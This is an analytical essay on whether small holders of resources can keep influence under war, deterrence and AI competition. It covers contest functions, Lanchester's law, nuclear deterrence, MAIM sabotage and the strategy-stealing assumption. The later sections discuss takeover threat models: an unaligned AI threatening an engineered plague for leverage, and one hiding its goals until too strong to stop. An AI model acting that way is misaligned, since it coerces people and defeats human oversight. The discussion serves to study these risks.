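The loser of a patent race often keeps a narrower patent, because an examiner divides the claims between the applicants. War has no equivalent examiner, and a defeated state can lose its territory, its government or its independence. Small holders therefore seem most likely to end up with nothing in war, and a lead in weapons looks like the surest way to win.

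### What a side keeps if it doesn't fight

Under the ratio form of the contest success function, a side that commits nothing loses everything, however little its rival commits. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, objected that states sometimes surrender and still keep something, partly because it costs the victor money and effort to find and carry off everything of value. He proposed an alternative that depends on the difference between the two sides' forces:

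p_1 = 1 / (1 + e^(k(x_2 − x_1)))

Here x_1 and x_2 are the amounts the two sides commit, and k sets how much a given difference matters. As before, p_1 can be a chance of winning or a share of the prize. If k is 0.04 and side 1 commits nothing, p_1 is 11.9% when side 2 commits 50 units, 1.8% when it commits 100 and 0.03% when it commits 200.

In Hirshleifer's example, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first side commits about 66 units of resources and gets 93.3% of the prize. The second commits nothing and keeps 6.7%, which is worth 6.7 to it. Committing one unit would gain the second side only about 0.25, and matching its rival would mean giving up 66 units for half the prize, worth 50. In a lottery contest with the same values, the weaker side would commit 16 units against 64 and win a fifth of the prize on average, leaving it a profit of only 4. Surrender can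 therefore leave a weak side better off than a contest it has a reasonable chance of winning, though the comparison depends on k.

Peace is also possible under the difference form. If the prize is worth 100 to both sides and k is 0.04, neither gains by arming, because the first unit raises a side's chance of winning by one percentage point, which is worth exactly what the unit costs. Under the ratio form, a single soldier wins everything against an unarmed rival, so at least one side always arms. Ewerhart and Sun, in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, extend the difference form to more contestants and find that at most one of them commits any resources unless luck plays only a small part.

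Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited open battlefields where both sides are well informed and weapons never lose their effect. The difference form suits wars with places to hide, poor information and a victor who gets tired or distracted. Under the difference form, extra troops help most when the armies are equal in size. Under the ratio form with r = 2, they help an army most when it is 58% of its rival's size. Ewerhart agrees with Hirshleifer that the difference form better matches accounts of real fighting on when extra troops help most.

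### Lanchester's square law

In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published a model of battle in which a modest advantage in numbers destroys the other side. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, sets it out for two forces that can all shoot at each other. Let A and B be the numbers still fighting, and let a and b be the number of enemies that each unit on the two sides knocks out per minute. Then

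dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the battle. If the units are equally good, this simplifies to A² − B². With 10 units against 8, the difference is 100 − 64 = 36, so the larger force still has 6 units when the smaller one is destroyed. A 25% advantage in numbers lets it destroy 8 units while losing 4.

The larger force's advantage grows as the battle goes on, because each loss removes a larger share of the smaller force's firepower. Suppose 10 units fight 8, and each unit knocks out a tenth of an enemy unit per minute. After one minute about 9.2 units remain against 7, and after three minutes about 7.9 against 5.2, so a lead of 25% has grown to about 50%.

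Numbers matter more than quality in this model because a force's strength rises with the square of its numbers but only in proportion to the quality of each unit. Eight units would each have to be 56% better than their opponents to draw with ten. An army half the size of its enemy would lose even if each of its units were three times as effective. A small holder with 1 unit against 99 would need that unit to be 9,801 times as good as each of its rival's to draw.

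In Lanchester's model the stronger side always wins, so Hirshleifer treats it as the case in which decisiveness, r, grows without limit, like an all-pay auction. The square in Lanchester's law is different from r = 2, under which the weaker side still has a chance of winning.

The law assumes that every unit can see and hit the enemy all the time, that nobody arrives or leaves, and that both sides fight until one has no units left. The commander of the weaker side can try to break each of these conditions. If the force of 8 catches its opponents in two separate groups of 5, it destroys the first with 6.2 units left and the second with 3.7 left. If both sides hide and can only fire at random into an area, the difference between their numbers stays constant, rather than the difference between the squares of their numbers, and a battle of 10 against 8 leaves 2 survivors. MacKay also describes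 a small force with far better weapons facing a crowd too large for everyone in it to use their weapons at once. Quality can then matter as much as numbers, at least early in the battle.

### How well the law fits recorded battles

The square law is popular in large part because J. H. Engel reported in 1954 that it matched the record of American losses in the 1945 Battle of Iwo Jima. Stymfal (2022) notes that analysts have since widely used it as the default for large modern battles.

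Later tests have mostly failed to support the square law. The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) counts nine tests on historical data, none of which could establish it. Fricker's *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) found that neither the square law nor the linear law, which describes random fire, fitted that campaign. Lucas and Turkes's *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (2004) found that several versions of the equations fitted about equally well, but none of the basic ones fitted particularly well. In *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025), the square law predicted daily losses at Kursk, the 1943 tank battle, less accurately than a constant average would have. The square law did much better in one of three tests on Iwo Jima.

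*Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010) describes a study of the Battle of Kursk by Lucas and Dinges, in which the square law explained 29% of the variation in daily losses and the linear law 62%. Dividing the battle into phases, such as an attack on prepared defences or a withdrawal, raised the figure for every law to about 80%. But the average losses in each phase, without any data on force sizes, also explained about 80%, which suggests that losses depended more on the type of fighting than on the number of soldiers.

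Pincombe and colleagues also found that, for most of the battle, how much small-arms ammunition the Germans used each day was unrelated to how many German soldiers were fighting. Lanchester's equations treat the number of soldiers as a measure of the number of shots, so they were unlikely to work.

MacKay is less troubled by the poor fit. A battle that met Lanchester's assumptions would be a continuous slaughter in which nobody could keep good records. The battles with good records tend to be strings of smaller engagements, which don't meet those assumptions. The tests also use daily losses, and a formula that predicts those badly could still predict the winner.

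### How often the stronger army wins

Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, estimated decisiveness, r, directly from the results of battles. The estimate was about 0.70 for 315 battles in seventeenth-century Europe and about 3.42 for 188 observations from the Second World War.

| Advantage of the stronger side | Seventeenth century | Second World War | Lanchester's model |
|---|---|---|---|
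| 25% | 54% | 68% | 100% |
| Twice as strong | 62% | 91% | 100% |
| Ten times as strong | 83% | 99.96% | 100% |

*The stronger side's chance of winning a battle between otherwise similar armies, calculated from Hwang's estimates.*

If these estimates are right, a small army in the seventeenth century won more often than its share of the soldiers would suggest, and a small army in the Second World War won far less often. But the older data measure strength by counting soldiers, while the newer data compare "combat power", which is meant to account for more than numbers. A better measure of strength should predict the winner better, so some of the rise in r may come from the measure rather than from a change in warfare. The bottom row also relies more on the formula than on data, since armies outnumbered ten to one usually avoid battle if they can.

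The ratio form fitted the seventeenth-century battles better than Hirshleifer's difference form did. This result is weak evidence about surrender, because a state that gave up without fighting doesn't appear in a list of battles.

Having better forces doesn't guarantee victory. Germany lost the Second World War even though Trevor Dupuy, a retired American colonel whom Hwang cites, found that its forces consistently fought more effectively than the Allies in 1943 and 1944.

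A high r is dangerous for a small state over a series of wars. Hirshleifer (2000), in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict*, expected one power to become dominant unless decisiveness was fairly low, because each success makes the next more likely. The urn with r above 1 gives the same result. Two famous leads in military technology should have given one power a good chance to become dominant.

### HMS Dreadnought

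Britain completed the battleship HMS *Dreadnought* in December 1906. It had ten 12-inch guns when most battleships had four, and its steam turbines made it about three knots faster. It outclassed every existing battleship, including Britain's own, and Britain had the most. Critics complained that the navy had thrown away its advantage. Admiral John Fisher, who had pushed for the ship, expected other countries to build similar ones soon, and the United States and Japan were already planning ships with many heavy guns. If he was right, Britain's old fleet would have lost its value even if Britain had waited, and another country would have taken the lead.

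Britain's lead over Germany in finished dreadnoughts lasted just under three years, until the first German one, SMS *Nassau*, entered service in October 1909. During that time Germany had to redesign its battleships, enlarge its docks and begin widening the Kiel Canal, which was too small for the new ships. The canal was not ready until 1914. Britain gained time and imposed large costs on its rival, but it won no territory or lasting political concession.

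Britain gained no more than that because German shipyards and gunmakers could already build large, modern warships. They mainly needed a new design, and anyone could see roughly what the British design was. Britain stayed ahead afterwards by outbuilding Germany, at great expense. In its 1909 naval programme alone, it committed to eight new dreadnoughts and battlecruisers.

The two fleets met at Jutland in May 1916, with 28 British dreadnought battleships against 16 German ones. According to Lanchester's square law, Britain should have sunk all 16 and had 23 left. But neither side lost a single dreadnought battleship, though both lost other ships. The German commander turned away when he met the whole British line, and his fleet escaped in the dark. Britain lost more ships and more than twice as many men. Its larger fleet never destroyed the smaller one, but it was still valuable because it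 kept up the blockade of Germany.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. The American monopoly lasted about four years, less than American officials had expected. As late as July 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

The American nuclear monopoly probably helped to deter an attack on Western Europe, though nobody can be sure that the Soviet Union would have attacked otherwise. During the Soviet blockade of West Berlin in 1948 and 1949, the United States moved bombers to Britain, and Soviet forces did not shoot down the aircraft supplying the city. But the monopoly did not prevent the blockade, stop the Soviet Union from installing communist governments across Eastern Europe, or lead it to accept the 1946 American plan for international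 control of atomic energy.

One reason was that the United States had very few bombs. Declassified figures put the stockpile at 9 in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. In May 1949 a committee of American officers estimated that a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities could kill 2.7 million people and destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industry, but would not by itself force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe.

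Most American leaders also rejected a preventive attack to protect their country's lead, and a threat to destroy cities is hard to believe in a dispute over the government of Poland. Meanwhile, Soviet spies inside the American programme supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, which the first Soviet bomb closely copied. The United States kept a large lead in the number of weapons for many years after 1949, but that lead became less useful as the Soviet Union gained the ability to hit back.

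### Why some leads last longer than others

Michael Horowitz, in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an armed force has to reorganise to use it. Rich rivals can quickly copy an expensive innovation if it fits their existing organisation. An innovation that requires new training, careers and command gives its first users a longer advantage, because rivals can't buy these with money alone. Aircraft carriers, for example, required both money and reorganisation, and few navies learned to use them well.

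This helps explain the German response to *Dreadnought*. A navy that already operated battleships could use a better one without changing much. The nuclear bomb was harder to make, but an air force that already had long-range bombers could deliver it with relatively little reorganisation.

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that imitation has since become much harder. Modern weapons combine so many advanced components that knowing the design is no longer enough to copy them, and much of the necessary knowledge lies in the experience of engineers and manufacturers. They contrast Germany's quick imitation of British battleships with China's slow effort to match the American F-22 stealth fighter. The F-22 prototype first flew in 1990. Despite extensive spying on American programmes, China did not fly its J-20 until 2011, and it long depended on Russian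 engines for the aircraft.

If they are right, a lead in weapons may now last for decades instead of three or four years. AI could be an exception, because someone who steals the file containing a trained model has the whole model, while someone who steals the drawings of a jet engine still has to learn to make it. But the thief would also need enough chips to run the model and armed forces able to use it, so Horowitz's point about organisation would still apply.

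### Why a weak nuclear state is hard to conquer

North Korea's population is less than half of South Korea's, 7% of the United States' and 2% of China's, and its economy is tiny compared with theirs. Before nuclear weapons, a state in its position would have needed a powerful ally to survive against a determined great power. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that North Korea's nuclear weapons now make it quite secure against invasion, even without an ally.

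A state can use nuclear weapons against an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so an attacker has to consider the damage it would suffer even if it won every battle. Suppose conquest is worth 1 to the attacker, and a single nuclear explosion in one of its cities would do 100 worth of damage. It should not attack if the chance of such an explosion is above 1%. Doubling its army doesn't change this unless the larger army reduces that chance.

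Nuclear deterrence breaks the pattern of a rank-order payoff. The United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea, but even the state with the fewest can deter an invasion if enough of its weapons would survive an attack. Strategists call this a secure second-strike capability. It gives the weaker state a minimum level of security, but acquiring it has a fixed cost, and most small states have no nuclear weapons.

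Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, where size and skill decide the winner, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, where each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A side doesn't need the larger army to bid. Suppose that each side would lose 100 in a nuclear war, that the weak state values keeping its government at 90, and that the strong state values removing that government at 1. The weak state would accept a risk of up to 90% before giving in, while the strong state would accept no more than 1%.

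Nuclear deterrence gives a weak state much less protection in disputes it cares less about, because it may not risk its own destruction over a distant island or a trade rule. Deterrence also doesn't raise its income. Kim Jong Un's government has kept power and resisted American pressure to give up its weapons, but North Korea has remained poor. If a rival gained a decisive economic advantage, a nuclear state could keep its independence and still end up with a tiny share of the world's resources.

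States without nuclear weapons lack the protection of nuclear deterrence. Fearon notes that drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and he expects early users of advanced military AI to be able to win territory in similar conflicts. If several states have the technology, he thinks it will favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground where sensors can detect them and accurate weapons can hit them.

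### What AI would have to do to remove this protection

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources that would allow its holder to dominate the world completely. Britain did not have one in 1906, and the United States probably didn't in 1945 either. A lead in AI would qualify today only if it let its holder overcome the nuclear weapons of every opposing state.

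Some officials and researchers take seriously the possibility that a lead in military technology could decide a conflict. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Mitre (2025) warned that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work, might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon". His example was an AI so good at finding weaknesses in computer systems that it could enable a "splendid first cyber strike" that would leave the enemy unable to respond.

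Fearon thinks AI could undo nuclear deterrence only by making possible either a first strike that destroyed or disabled an enemy's weapons or a nearly perfect defence against any that remained. He considers both unlikely, mainly because so many things would have to work at once. As a rough illustration, if an enemy had 50 weapons and each attempt to destroy one had an independent 99% chance of success, the chance of destroying all 50 would be about 61%.

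| Chance of destroying each weapon | Chance of destroying all 50 |
|---|---|
| 95% | 8% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |
| 99.98% | 99% |

An attacker willing to accept only a 1% chance of retaliation would have to destroy each weapon with 99.98% reliability. It would face submarines, mobile launchers and decoys, and could not rehearse the full operation. Fearon adds that even a very intelligent machine could not reliably estimate the chance of success without realistic tests. He cites Edward Geist's argument that combining the data from all the necessary sensors may be impossible for any computer.

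The calculation would change if one failure could disable every weapon at once. A cyberattack on the command system is the most obvious way this could happen, which is why Mitre's example matters more than a better missile would. Fearon replies that states can isolate these systems more thoroughly from outside networks and use printed codes. An attack on communications would also have only a temporary effect, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered.

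Even if AI could stop every missile, an enemy could still smuggle a bomb into a port or place one on the seabed in advance. Russia has already developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences. The only capability Fearon has no answer to is AI that could control the minds of leaders or military officers, which he considers fanciful.

His argument is strongest when the weaker state has time to respond. Hiding weapons, adding decoys and rebuilding communications can take years, and he accepts that how fast a state does this depends on its politics and organisation. If a lead in AI grew quickly and in secret, the old defences could stop working before the new ones were ready. Large nuclear powers would have more time than a state like North Korea, which has fewer weapons and ways to deliver them.

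Beliefs could be dangerous even if Fearon is right about the technology. In the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that a state may attack first because it fears that a rival will soon be able to disarm it. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows what rivals' AI can do, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage disagrees because he thinks speed itself leads companies and governments to neglect safety and security.

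AI could also spread the ability to cause mass harm. Fearon worries more about individuals and small groups obtaining biological or chemical weapons than about one state dominating the rest. Even a group with almost no resources could then do enormous damage, though it would not necessarily gain much bargaining power. A state that threatens retaliation has to survive to benefit from a deal, and other governments know where to find it, whereas a terrorist group may not want a deal at all.

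### Sabotage as a deterrent

A state that fears falling behind can also try to stop the leader before its AI becomes decisive. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, calls the resulting stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction. AI projects are vulnerable to cyberattack and other sabotage, so a state racing for dominance should expect rivals to damage its project. The paper describes MAIM as a situation that may soon exist between major powers and proposes ways to keep it stable, but does not recommend attacking other countries' data centres.

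If Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) works, first place is worth less, because the leader cannot safely use its lead to pull further away. The follower only needs to be able to damage the leader's AI, not match it. Sabotaging a project may take far fewer resources than building one, much as a few nuclear weapons can offset a much larger army.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence is better than a race but has several weaknesses. Threats of sabotage could escalate into war, and they would probably slow AI development without stopping it for good. Security that protects models from theft would also weaken the deterrent. If developers protected their projects well against hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of a missile attack would remain, a dangerously unstable situation.

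Mueller also points out that a state may not know who sabotaged its data centre. Threats of retaliation work poorly against an attacker who can stay hidden. That makes sabotage easier to carry out, but it also means a victim could blame the wrong country.

The case for sabotaging a rival's AI project depends on how much a lead in AI is worth. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons will keep protecting the states that have them, China and the United States have less reason to risk a war over who builds AGI first. If he is wrong, they have a strong reason to interfere with each other's projects while they still can. Either way, a state with neither nuclear weapons nor the means to sabotage a well-defended data centre would have to rely on allies.

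## Can a group still keep its share of influence by copying its rivals?

A group too weak to deter a rival might still keep up by doing whatever the rival does. Christiano builds his argument about the long-run future on this idea. Suppose unaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, controls 1% of the world's resources, and humans control the other 99%. Humans could divide into 99 groups, each equal to the AI in resources and in skill at gaining influence. The AI and the 99 groups would then be in the same position, so each could expect 1% of the influence over the future, and humans together could expect 99%.

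He calls the premise the strategy-stealing assumption. It is the assumption that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain long-run influence, a human group of similar size has an analogous strategy that gains about as much flexible influence, which people can decide later how to use. The name comes from game theory. Nobody has to watch the AI and imitate it, because an aligned AI, one that does what its users want, would search for plans by the same methods and should find equally good ones.

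Christiano admits he has no clean argument for the assumption. He doesn't think it is really true, but he considers it close enough to use as a default, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. He worries most that people may learn to build very capable AI before they learn to give it their own goals. Building such an AI would then be a good strategy only for someone who shared its goals.

The 99% is an average over possible futures, so humans could still end up with much less. The argument also works only for a majority copying a minority. If a majority gains influence by working only with people who share its values, a minority can't match it by doing the same, because it has fewer people to work with.

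### Taylor's two theorems

Christiano's argument relies on Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In a unit-sum game, each player chooses an action, and the rules divide a total reward of 1 among the players. The division can also depend on a fact nobody knows yet, such as which raw material will turn out to be valuable. The game is symmetric if two players who swapped actions would also swap rewards. A coalition is a set of players who choose their actions together, possibly at random.

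The first theorem shows that in some symmetric games, a coalition of just over half the players can get nearly everything. Suppose 100 players each pick a whole number from 1 to 1,000, and those who pick the most popular number split a prize equally. If a coalition of 51 players all pick the same randomly drawn number, that number will be the most popular. Each of the 49 outsiders has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching it, and would then share the prize with at least 51 others. Together the outsiders get less than 0.1% of the prize on average. With more numbers to choose from, they would get even less.

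The second theorem covers majorities. For any whole number k above 1, a coalition with at least a fraction (k − 1)/k of the players can secure an average share of at least (k − 1)/k. Suppose the coalition has 70 players and its rivals have 30. It forms two teams of 30, with ten players left over. Each team chooses its actions by the rivals' method, making its own random draws if the rivals choose at random. The three teams of 30 are interchangeable under the rules, so they get equal shares on average. Those shares can't add up to more than 1, so the rivals get at most a third and the coalition gets at least two thirds.

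| Coalition's share of the players | Copies of the rival side it can form | Average share it can secure |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99 | 99% |
| 90% | 9 | 90% |
| 70% | 2 | 66.7% |
| 66% | 1 | 50% |
| 51% | 1 | 50% |

*Calculated from Taylor's second theorem, with all the other players united against the coalition.*

The copying strategy requires each team to coordinate only as well as its rivals do, so a majority can use it without being better at keeping secrets. In the number game, the 51 depend on secrecy, because outsiders who discovered their number could pick it too and collect 49% of the prize. Taylor thinks a small group may find it easier to spy on a large one than the reverse.

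The majority needs to know its rivals' strategy. Even then, it may not be able to make the same moves, because a good way to gain resources in one place may be useless in another. It would have to work out how its rivals turn their circumstances into a plan, then apply that method to its own circumstances. Taylor doesn't say how it could do this.

### Why copying can't guarantee more

A reply to Taylor's post points out that the second theorem is sharp, meaning that no strategy can guarantee a majority more than the theorem's bound in every symmetric game. Suppose five players each choose red or blue, and those who chose the less popular colour split the prize. Two allies choose different colours. If the other three all choose blue, the ally on red wins everything. The three do best by splitting two to one. If two of them choose blue and one chooses red, red has one player from each side,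 so each side gets half the prize. The three make up 60% of the players but can't get more than 50% of the prize, even if they see their rivals' choices first.

The same thing can happen to coalitions with almost two thirds of the players. Suppose 101 players choose among 34 colours, and those on the least popular colours split the prize. A group of 34 allies puts one member on each colour. The other 67 players can't put two members on every colour, so each of the least popular colours has at most one of them. The allies therefore get at least half the prize. If the larger side had one more member, it could put two on every colour and get two thirds.

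Crowding lowers payoffs in these games, but size is an advantage in many real contests, so the results are worst cases rather than forecasts. They still show that a majority can copy its rivals perfectly and get less than its share.

Both theorems also assume that the total is fixed. Christiano thinks this is roughly right for the very long run. Colonising space sooner would bring more resources, but today's decisions change the date by decades, which is short compared with astronomical timescales. The main exception he gives is extinction.

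Lukas Finnveden, in a comment on Christiano's post, points out that a side can bargain by threatening destruction. An AI that doesn't need living humans could threaten to release an engineered plague, and humans can't make the same threat in return. If an AI with a 1% share could credibly threaten a 50% chance of destroying everything, humans who cared only about their expected share would give up as much as half of their 99% to avoid that. The AI could then end up with about half of everything.

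### When only first place counts

A winner-take-all contest can be a symmetric unit-sum game, so the second theorem still applies. If the AI and the 99 human groups are equally strong, each wins 1% of the time, however decisive the contest is. The human side keeps its 99% chance of winning, but one group gets the whole prize and the others get nothing. The losing groups do well only if the winner wants similar things or chooses to share.

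A group also has to copy its rivals almost perfectly if the contest is very decisive. Some goals may make influence easier to gain. In his comment, Finnveden puts several of the failures Christiano describes in this category, including that people can more easily build AI for goals that are easy to check and coordinate more easily around simple goals. Suppose these disadvantages mean that each human group achieves less than the AI does with the same resources.

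| Each human group's effectiveness | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 5 | r = 10 | r without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the AI's | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 10% lower | 98.9% | 98.8% | 98.3% | 97.2% | 0 |
| Half the AI's | 98.0% | 96.1% | 75.6% | 8.8% | 0 |

*Chance that one of 99 separate human groups beats the AI, calculated from the ratio form.*

At moderate values of r, the number of human groups makes up for their weakness, but in an all-pay auction, the 99 slightly worse copies all lose. If the groups pooled their resources, they would have 49.5 times the AI's strength even if they were only half as effective, and would win.

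In his 2025 talk on whether good values can compete, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes rivals that nobody with ordinary goals would want to copy. His main example is a "locust-like" value system, whose holders want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. They might burn up a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something else would refuse. But if the first to arrive gets the whole of the next galaxy, being 1% faster could decide who gets it.

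How much this matters depends partly on whether late arrivals can take what others hold. One reader who replied to the talk thought there was perhaps an 80% chance that space warfare mostly favours defenders, and guessed that unrestrained competition with locusts would lose about 20% of the future's value. Strong defences would let each group keep what it had already reached, so the universe would be more like many prizes than one. But they wouldn't help a slower group reach unclaimed galaxies first.

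### One holder with 30% against seventy with 1% each

The strategy-stealing assumption compares groups of similar size, and a group with 1% of the resources may be unable to copy a rival with 30%. For example, if a competitive AI model takes a tenth of the world's chips to train, the small group can't train one, however well it understands the method. Seventy such groups together have 70% of the resources, but how much influence they get depends on how they organise.

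| How the seventy organise | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 | r without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All separate | 93% | 70% | 7% | 0 |
| Two blocs of 30, with ten holders separate | 79% | 70% | 67% | 67% |
| One bloc of 70 | 60% | 70% | 84% | 100% |

*Combined chance that the seventy beat a single holder with 30%, calculated from the ratio form.*

When the contest is decisive, the largest holder takes the prize unless enough of the seventy act together. The copies in Taylor's proof are two blocs of 30, and between them they win about two thirds of the time or more at every value of r in the table. A single bloc does better than two when r is above 1 and worse when r is below 1.

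A bloc is hard to hold together. If its 70 members shared the prize equally, each would get 1.4%. The 30% holder could offer 2% each to 21 of them, which would give its side 51% of the resources. It would then win the auction, pay out 42% of the prize and keep 58%. The other 49 would get nothing. After a victory by the bloc, any 36 members could similarly exclude the other 34, whom they outnumber. Members might refuse to join either scheme if they expected to be excluded next or didn't trust the 30% holder to pay.

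Christiano expects groups with different goals to move towards efficient agreements over time, because otherwise they would be passing up changes that everyone would prefer. He acknowledges that bargaining can fail. Wei Dai replied in a comment on the post that this amounts to saying coordination is easy in the long run, when it could be hard. Even an efficient agreement may leave a small holder with very little. For example, a deal that gives everything to the 30% holder is economically efficient, because nobody else can gain unless that holder loses.

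### Drawing lots among allies

Allies who don't want to run a bloc together could draw lots and give all their resources to one of them. If the seventy did this, the member they drew would hold 70% and win the auction. Each would have a 1-in-70 (1.4%) chance of controlling everything, compared with none if they stayed separate. In a lottery contest, the draw would leave each member's overall chance of winning at 1%, because a 1-in-70 chance of holding 70% is worth the same as holding 1%. At r = 0.5, the draw would cut each member's chance from 1.3% to 0.9%.

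A smaller draw would be better for the small holders in it. Against a rival with 30%, 31 holders are enough to win if all the others stay separate, and each of the 31 would have a 3.2% chance of taking everything. But leaving out too many holders creates a stronger rival. In this case, the remaining 39 could hold their own draw and beat both the 31 and the original rival.

Drawing lots works best for people who care about what happens to the prize and not about who controls it. Suppose each ally values another ally's victory at 90% of its own. Drawing lots then gives each ally about 90% of the value of winning, although each has only a 1.4% chance of winning. If they cared only about their own power, each would get 1.4% of that value.

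Before the contest, someone has to make the losers of the draw hand over their resources. A court or a trusted third party could do this while no one is strong enough to ignore it. After the contest, the winner owes the others nothing, so there is nothing to enforce. But if the winner changes its mind or turns out to have lied about its goals, the others have already given away everything they could have used to stop it.

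### Sharing the prize before anyone has won it

Rivals with different goals need the winner to pay them. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) proposed that AI companies promise, before any of them has a serious prospect of extremely large profits, to give away part of any they earn. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% of profits above 10%.

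| Company's profit | Gives away | Keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.009% | 0.991% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 8.2% |
| 50% | 21.8% | 28.2% |

*All figures are percentages of world output, calculated from the proposed schedule.*

A promise to share its winnings costs a company little while the winner is unknown. In one example by O'Keefe and colleagues, a company has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060. If it won, it would owe about $488 billion a year, but because that is unlikely and far off, the promise costs only about $650 million in today's terms. The company would be tempted to break the promise later, once it knew it had won. Careful drafting could close some loopholes, but O'Keefe and colleagues concede that the clause probably can't by itself deal with a company that deliberately breaks its obligations.

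The money would also go to humanity broadly, with particular attention to people harmed by AI. A losing competitor would have no special claim to it, and a losing country would depend on whoever distributed it. The proposal sets a minimum for what losers get, but it doesn't give each holder a share in proportion to its resources.

Governments could instead agree on shares directly. Forethought calculates the gain from such a deal between the United States and China, assuming that every tenfold increase in resources is worth the same. With even odds, the race is worth only as much to each side as a guaranteed 1% of the total, so a deal leaves the other 98% to divide. This gain falls to about 60% if one side has a 90% chance of winning, and to 8.8% if it has a 99% chance.

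At those last odds, the weaker side is a small holder with a 1% chance of winning. It would accept anything above 0.011% of the total, and the stronger side would give up at most 8.8%, so a deal could leave the weaker side with far less than 1% or several times more, depending on how well it bargained. If both sides agree on the odds, they should prefer an early deal, because the expected gain from a deal shrinks as the likely winner becomes clearer.

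Enforcing the deal is harder. Once one side can take almost everything, it has little reason to fear sanctions or a bad reputation. Forethought considers several solutions. The two sides could grow at the same pace and punish small breaches before either got far ahead, but one of them might build the decisive technology in secret. If each could inspect the other's AI systems, they could give those systems control of weapons and design them to punish any breach, even one by their own side. They could also build a joint force to enforce the treaty, or merge some of their institutions so that each depended on the other.

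All of these must be in place before anyone wins, and most work by preventing a complete victory. A time-limited deal is easier to sign but weaker, because whichever side is stronger when it expires can demand better terms. Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work between great powers, but is more hopeful than not.

A small holder could also buy part of the prize in advance. Bostrom's *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* proposes letting foreign governments and their citizens buy shares in a leading AI company, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. Someone who owned 1% of every serious competitor would own 1% of the winner, even if the race were winner-take-all. This requires no new treaty, but the winner's government would have to keep respecting foreign shareholders' rights after the company had become the most valuable in the world.

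Owning shares gives a small investor a proportional part of a company's profits, but not necessarily of its control. An investor with 1% of the shares gets 1% of the dividends but can lose every vote on how the company uses its power. If a group wants influence over the future rather than income, buying shares may only replace one rank-order contest with another, the shareholder vote.

### Stopping a rival instead of copying it

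A majority may be able to shut down a dangerous minority instead of competing with it. In a comment on Christiano's post, Rohin Shah notes that humans with 99% of the resources could do better by acting together to shut down an unaligned AI than by copying it. If r is 2, pooling their resources would raise their chance of winning from 99% to 99.99%. Shah doubts that humans would start from such a strong position. He usually worries about scenarios in which people fail to align AI and deploy it anyway, and he expects unaligned AI to get most of the resources in those scenarios.

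The majority has to recognise the danger and act before its rival wins. An AI that hid its goals could look like any other until it was too strong to stop. Members of the majority would also have to share the burden of acting. Finnveden points out that small groups have less reason to spend resources on things that benefit everyone, such as a lower risk of extinction, so each of the 99 groups may prefer to leave the task to the others and save its own resources for the contest.

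Carlsmith distinguishes rivals who would accept a deal from rivals who wouldn't. Two ordinary states in an arms race would both prefer smaller arsenals, so an enforceable agreement would help both. "Locusts", agents that like building weapons and using up resources, would refuse. The majority would have to prevent anyone from creating such agents, or keep them too weak to matter, possibly by limiting space colonisation, technology or military power. He thinks the best futures would need a good deal of this control, even though it risks tyranny or stagnation.

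That control would have to last as long as anyone could still create a dangerous rival. It would also make the enforcer dominant, since a body able to stop any 1% holder could stop a harmless one too. Small holders would need a way to restrain the enforcer, such as a veto over its weapons or control of some of its forces, and they would have to secure it before handing over power.
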